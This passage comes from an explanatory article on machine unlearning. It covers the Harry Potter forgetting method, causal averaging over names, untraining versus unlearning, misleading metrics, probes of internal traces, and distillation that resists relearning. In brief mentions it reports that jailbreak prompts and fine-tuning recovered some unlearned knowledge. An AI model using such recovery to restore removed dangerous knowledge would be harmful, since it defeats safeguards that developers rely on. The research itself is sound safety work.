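1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the books, so that it becomes even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. This is the reinforced model.
2. Have GPT-4 list distinctive terms in the books and suggest generic replacements, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The final list had about 1,500 terms.
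3. Run the original model on the text with the replacements, and lower the score of every token that the reinforced model favours more. The token with the highest remaining score becomes the label.
4. Fine-tune the original model to predict these labels from the original text, with the real names in it.

As with a cue, the model is trained on the original text, using its own response to the edited text as the target. The name "Harry Potter" has to stay in the training input because the training is meant to break its link to "magic".

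The formula for lowering the scores is

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where each v is a list of raw scores, one for each possible next token. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that are higher in the reinforced model. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. The table applies the formula to the words "Harry Potter studies", with invented scores.

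| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Generic | Generic without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 6.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| at | 5.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| the | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| law | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The score for "magic" rises by 0.8 in the reinforced model, so the formula lowers it by 5 × 0.8 = 4. The label becomes "the", as in "the sciences". Without ReLU, the label would be "law" merely because training on the books made that word less likely.

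The formula can fail when used alone. If the original model scores "Ron" slightly higher than "Hermione" and the reinforced model does the reverse, "Ron" keeps its high score and remains the label. Replacing the names helps because the original model is then less likely to predict either one. The full method computes v_baseline from the text with the names replaced and v_reinforced from the original text.

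Fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. The next table shows how it changed the actual probabilities after "Harry Potter studies".

| Next token | Before | After 80 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.094 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.275 | 0.574 |
| law | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

Because each label is a single token, the model also becomes more certain than the generic prediction justifies, and by the end it assigns more than half of the probability to "the".

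On 300 prompts about the books, a score for familiarity with Harry Potter fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability fell slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, going from 57.7% to 55.7%. Name replacement alone could lower familiarity as much but damaged general ability more. Using the reinforced model alone left much of the familiarity in place.

Replacing names also creates contradictions. The sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would teach the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss and making the replacements less likely once the original name had appeared.

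### What the model could still recall

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to another series. They released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained to unlearn Harry Potter. They suspected that the familiarity score overstated how much the model had forgotten, because a model must write Harry Potter terms to score high, and the training had taught this one to avoid them. When they asked trivia questions instead, the model did about as well as the original. On easy questions with two options, a simple classifier could also predict the right answer from the model's activations as accurately as from the original's.

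Jailbreak prompts and short plot summaries brought back some of the model's familiarity with the books. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, raised it close to the original model's starting level. The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because a model trained without the books would also learn something from those sentences, and there was no such model to compare against.

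The evidence from other languages is mixed. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the unlearned model remained less familiar with the books than the original. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which the model, asked in Russian, correctly explains who Harry Potter and Dumbledore are. The model may have lost details of the plot but kept basic facts that some prompts can still elicit.

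The model also makes false statements that a retrained model would be unlikely to make. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), it denies that the "Harry Potter" book series exists. A model retrained without the novels would still have been trained on news stories and encyclopedia articles about them. Eldan and Russinovich had anticipated this kind of side effect, since their training text included about a million tokens of synthetic articles and discussions as well as the novels. Lynch and colleagues found that the model had also lost some knowledge of two related subjects, English mythology and the production of the films.

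### Averaging over other people's facts

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) revised the method to make a model forget one person but retain everything else in a document about them. One example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau in 1819. The model should no longer be able to answer where he was born, but should still be able to answer that Rantzau is in Holstein.

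They treat the facts about Wattenbach as a confounder, a hidden cause of both the text so far and the next word. Let X be the text so far, Y the next word and E the facts. The target is the prediction that remains after averaging over facts he might have had:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, E = e) · P(E = e)

where the sum covers every possible set of facts e. The model has learned only the real facts, so Liu and colleagues borrowed alternatives from other people. They replaced Wattenbach's name with another person's, told the model to use what it knew about that person, and recorded its predictions. They then moved any probability on the borrowed name back to "Wattenbach", which prevents the contradiction between Harry and Jon. They repeated this for 20 names, averaged the predictions with equal weights, and trained the model to match the average on Wattenbach's Wikipedia page.

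Eldan and Russinovich's name replacement corresponds to using a single name, which supplies one set of false facts. Suppose instead that there are 20 people, and for each one the model gives a probability of 0.80 to a different birthplace and 0.05 to a reply such as "I don't know". Averaged over the 20 people, each birthplace gets 0.80 / 20 = 0.04, while "I don't know" stays at 0.05 and becomes the most likely reply.

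In more than 90% of its answers to questions about the forgotten people, Liu and colleagues' model said that the information was unavailable, although they had trained it only on Wikipedia text and never on such replies. With one name, it invented facts more often. The method also preserved most of the model's other knowledge without any training on documents it was meant to remember. It resisted two kinds of jailbreak, but Liu and colleagues point out that others might still work.

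Using more names did not bring the model closer to a retrained one on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is first trained on facts about fictitious authors and then made to forget some of them. Retraining takes little compute here because the facts come from a short fine-tuning run. The version with one name was closer to the retrained model, and both concentrated their predictions on a few options. Averaging over 20 names spread the predictions more evenly. A model that has never heard of an author may confidently make something up, so a developer who wants it to admit ignorance needs a different target than the retrained model.

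### When the retrained model still knows

A retrained model may also get the answers right. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) shows this with models that predict which S&P 500 stocks will be most volatile over the next five days. These models take only 3 to 18 minutes to retrain, so Ye could make 3,200 comparisons between a model and its retrained counterpart.

One comparison tested how well a model ranked stocks in 2020, the year of the COVID crash. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. A model trained on five years of data that included 2020 scored 0.55, and the model retrained without 2020 scored 0.51, so nearly all of the first model's skill on that year came from patterns in the other years.

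Some unlearning methods aim to make a model predict badly on the deleted data. Ye applied one that pushes those predictions towards random noise. As the predictions got closer to noise, the model's score on a later test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Exact retraining without the 2020 data had slightly improved that score.

Other methods also usually failed to match the retrained model. Ye tried four methods on three kinds of model, and only one of the twelve combinations stayed close to retraining across all the training periods. That combination raised the model's error on 2020 until it reached a fixed threshold, which happened to be near the right value. The same threshold would have been too high for a calmer year, and finding the right threshold requires the retrained model.

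Ye also had to decide what deleting a year means. A price change on a day in March 2020 is part of what the model predicts for the days just before it and part of the 64-day history the model reads for later days. Deleting 2020 from the histories as well as the predictions removed about 25% more training examples. The phrase "delete 2020" in a contract doesn't specify which deletion is meant, much as "remove the user's opinion" doesn't specify what should replace it.

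### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" is used for two different goals. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, while unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

In one example, a model is trained on a set of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. The developer wants the model to forget two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it learned from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

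If D is the training set, S the examples to forget and S_full all the examples of the same concept, the targets are:

| Goal | Reference model |
|---|---|
| Untraining | retrained on D without S |
| Unlearning | retrained on D without S_full |

Someone who withdraws their personal data is asking for untraining, while a developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons needs unlearning, because a few sample documents represent a much larger body of material. The two goals coincide only when the forget set S contains every relevant example.

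Under this distinction, Ye's retrained model could be a correct target and still predict 2020 well, because the licence covered one year of data, not the general behaviour of markets. The Harry Potter experiment is ambiguous on this point. Eldan and Russinovich define their goal as retraining without the books, which is untraining, but they trained on articles about the books and tested for any familiarity with the Harry Potter world.

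Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a few examples don't determine what S_full should contain. Passages about Hogwarts could represent Harry Potter, stories about wizards or children's fiction in general. A developer has to choose among these, and the choice affects which answers the model should still give after unlearning.

### The case for controlling outputs instead

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject the retrained model as a standard in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They say people should prefer a model that trained on their data but is guaranteed not to reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but might reveal such facts.

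One of their arguments is that similar weights do not ensure similar behaviour. Take the model f(x) = a · b · x. Changing b by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 · a · x, which is tiny if a is 1 and large if a is 10,000. This is a good objection to methods that measure the distance between two sets of weights. It is weaker against the formal definition, which limits the difference in probability for every set of weights, so the same limit applies to anything computed from the weights, including the answers.

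They also argue that a company could fake the evidence. It could show a customer a training record that omits the customer's data, even though training with the data could have produced the same weights. A trusted auditor might prevent this but would complicate the process.

Their most important argument is that retraining can fail to achieve what the user wanted. Generative models have reproduced copyrighted material that was not in their training data, and a model might infer a private fact from other facts. Making a model identical to a retrained one does not prevent either problem.

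Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the comparison with a statistical bound on bad outputs. For example, if 300 randomly chosen prompts cause no leak, a developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such prompts would cause one. Users can understand this kind of claim, and checking it requires no retraining.

Such a bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the rare prompt that works. It also doesn't cover someone who fine-tunes the model, because the developer tested a different version. The approach doesn't satisfy a person or licence holder who objects to any use of the data, so it is better suited to removing harmful outputs than to meeting a request for deletion.

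### Scores that look like forgetting

Even when retraining is the right target, a model can do well on common unlearning tests while remaining far from that target. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined such tests in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. TOFU's measure of forgetting compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to a fixed set of answers, including a paraphrase of the correct one. Its best value is 0. Cho and colleagues trained a model to forget 1% of the data by reversing the loss, and its score improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet when they asked about the parents of one author in the data, the model still gave the original answer word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the model's score was −31.05.

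Their alternative has both models write answers and measures how likely each finds the other's:

FADE = KL(p_retrained ‖ p_unlearned) + KL(p_unlearned ‖ p_retrained)

By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. Liu and colleagues used the older TOFU measure to compare one name with twenty, so their result would be more secure if it also held under FADE.

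The same problem appears with images. Cho and colleagues prompted image models that had never seen Van Gogh's style to imitate it, and the models consistently produced brown and blue colours and wavy backgrounds. Models that had unlearned the style produced inconsistent or neutral styles. A classifier that checked only whether the pictures looked like Van Gogh's still gave the unlearned models nearly perfect scores.

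Many methods miss the retrained model because they aim past it. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) analyse a common objective:

loss on the retained data − ρ · loss on the forgotten data

Retraining corresponds to ρ = 0, which ignores the forgotten data. Any positive ρ rewards the model for getting them wrong. For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive the size of the resulting gap. With one forgotten example, the prediction error on it is

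e_retrained / (1 − ρk)

where k measures how unusual the example is compared with the retained data. Suppose k is 0.5 and the original model's error is 2. Retraining raises the error to 3. Minimising the objective with ρ = 0.5 raises it to 4, and with ρ = 1 to 6. As ρ approaches 2, the error grows without limit.

Stopping unlearning early, when the loss on the forgotten data matches the retrained model's, doesn't ensure that the outputs match too. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues matched several methods to the retrained model's loss on the forgotten class, but the resulting models' outputs still differed from the retrained model's and from one another's.

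### Traces inside the model

A model can also stop naming a class of images while still distinguishing it internally. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The table shows percent accuracy on one forgotten class from CIFAR-10, which has 10 image classes, and one from CIFAR-100, which has 100.

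| Model | CIFAR-10, model's own answers | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, model's own answers | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained | 0 | 77.4 | 0 | 85.2 |
| Trained on random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 79.0 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 0 | 67.2 |

SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original on the forgotten data, and NegGrad+ reverses the loss on that data. Both methods stop the model from giving the forgotten class as an answer, but a probe can still identify the class most of the time. Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods mainly break the connection between the activations and the final layer.

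The retrained model's scores make these results less alarming. It was retrained without the class, yet the probe scored 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on CIFAR-100, because features learned from other images also help to distinguish the missing class. The CIFAR-100 score is higher than that of any unlearned model in the table. Only a score well above the retrained model's, such as 92.5% for random labels on CIFAR-10, suggests that knowledge of the class itself has survived. Lynch and colleagues had no such baseline when they probed the Harry Potter model.

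In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten image classifiers without one class, both to serve as a reference and to see how much retrained models differ among themselves. They then compared activations on the forgotten class using a similarity measure that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. Another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten, and the original model had 0.58. The unlearning methods SCRUB and Amnesiac both reduced accuracy on the class to zero, but they scored 0.52 and 0.09, so they had moved the model's activations further from those of retrained models.

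A privacy test in the same study shows a similar overshoot. In the test, an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether particular images were in its training data. The detection rate was 26.3% for the retrained model and 4.2% for Amnesiac. Since the retrained model never saw the images, a rate far below its own is a sign of unusual behaviour rather than more complete forgetting, although researchers usually treat a lower rate as better.

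Differences in activations matter in practice if someone can use them to restore the forgotten knowledge. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few images of the forgotten class and found that models with these differences could recover that knowledge faster.

### Matching the right outputs and still relearning

All these methods approximate the retrained model, so their failures might come from poor targets. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ruled out that possibility in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by using a retrained model as the teacher.

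They trained a small language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, called the retrained model, on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the retrained model's full probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the retrained model fell almost to zero.

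Finally, they fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The student that started from the bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the others. The student that started from random weights was about as slow as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The result was the same with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

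The two students gave nearly identical answers before this test, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. Fine-tuning can suppress an ability with changes that are easy to reverse. This fits the finding that the attention heads carrying a cue's influence remain after consistency training.

Developers rarely have a retrained teacher, so Lee and colleagues tested a practical substitute. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trained a new model from random weights to match the unlearned model's outputs. The new model was much slower to relearn than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slow as a retrained model. Its training included Korean text, but the unlearned model's predictions on that text were nearly useless, so the new model could learn little from them.

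The student can be only as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left a model with 80% accuracy on the operations to keep and 1.3% on those to forget. Another method left 62% accuracy on the operations to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, and distilling that model gave less protection.

Training from random weights costs about as much as retraining. Its advantage is that nobody has to find and label all the unwanted material in the original data. Standard unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data, and the distillation step needs none. To reduce the computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

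new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · random noise

The method, called UNDO, then repairs the damaged model by training it to match the undamaged one. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1 nothing of the old model remains. With a larger α, relearning was slower but the model needed more training to repair, while the amount of noise mattered less. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining takes.

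The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar balance between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on. A company with the full training data could repair it more thoroughly. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, so unlearning the dangerous material first would add little to their costs.
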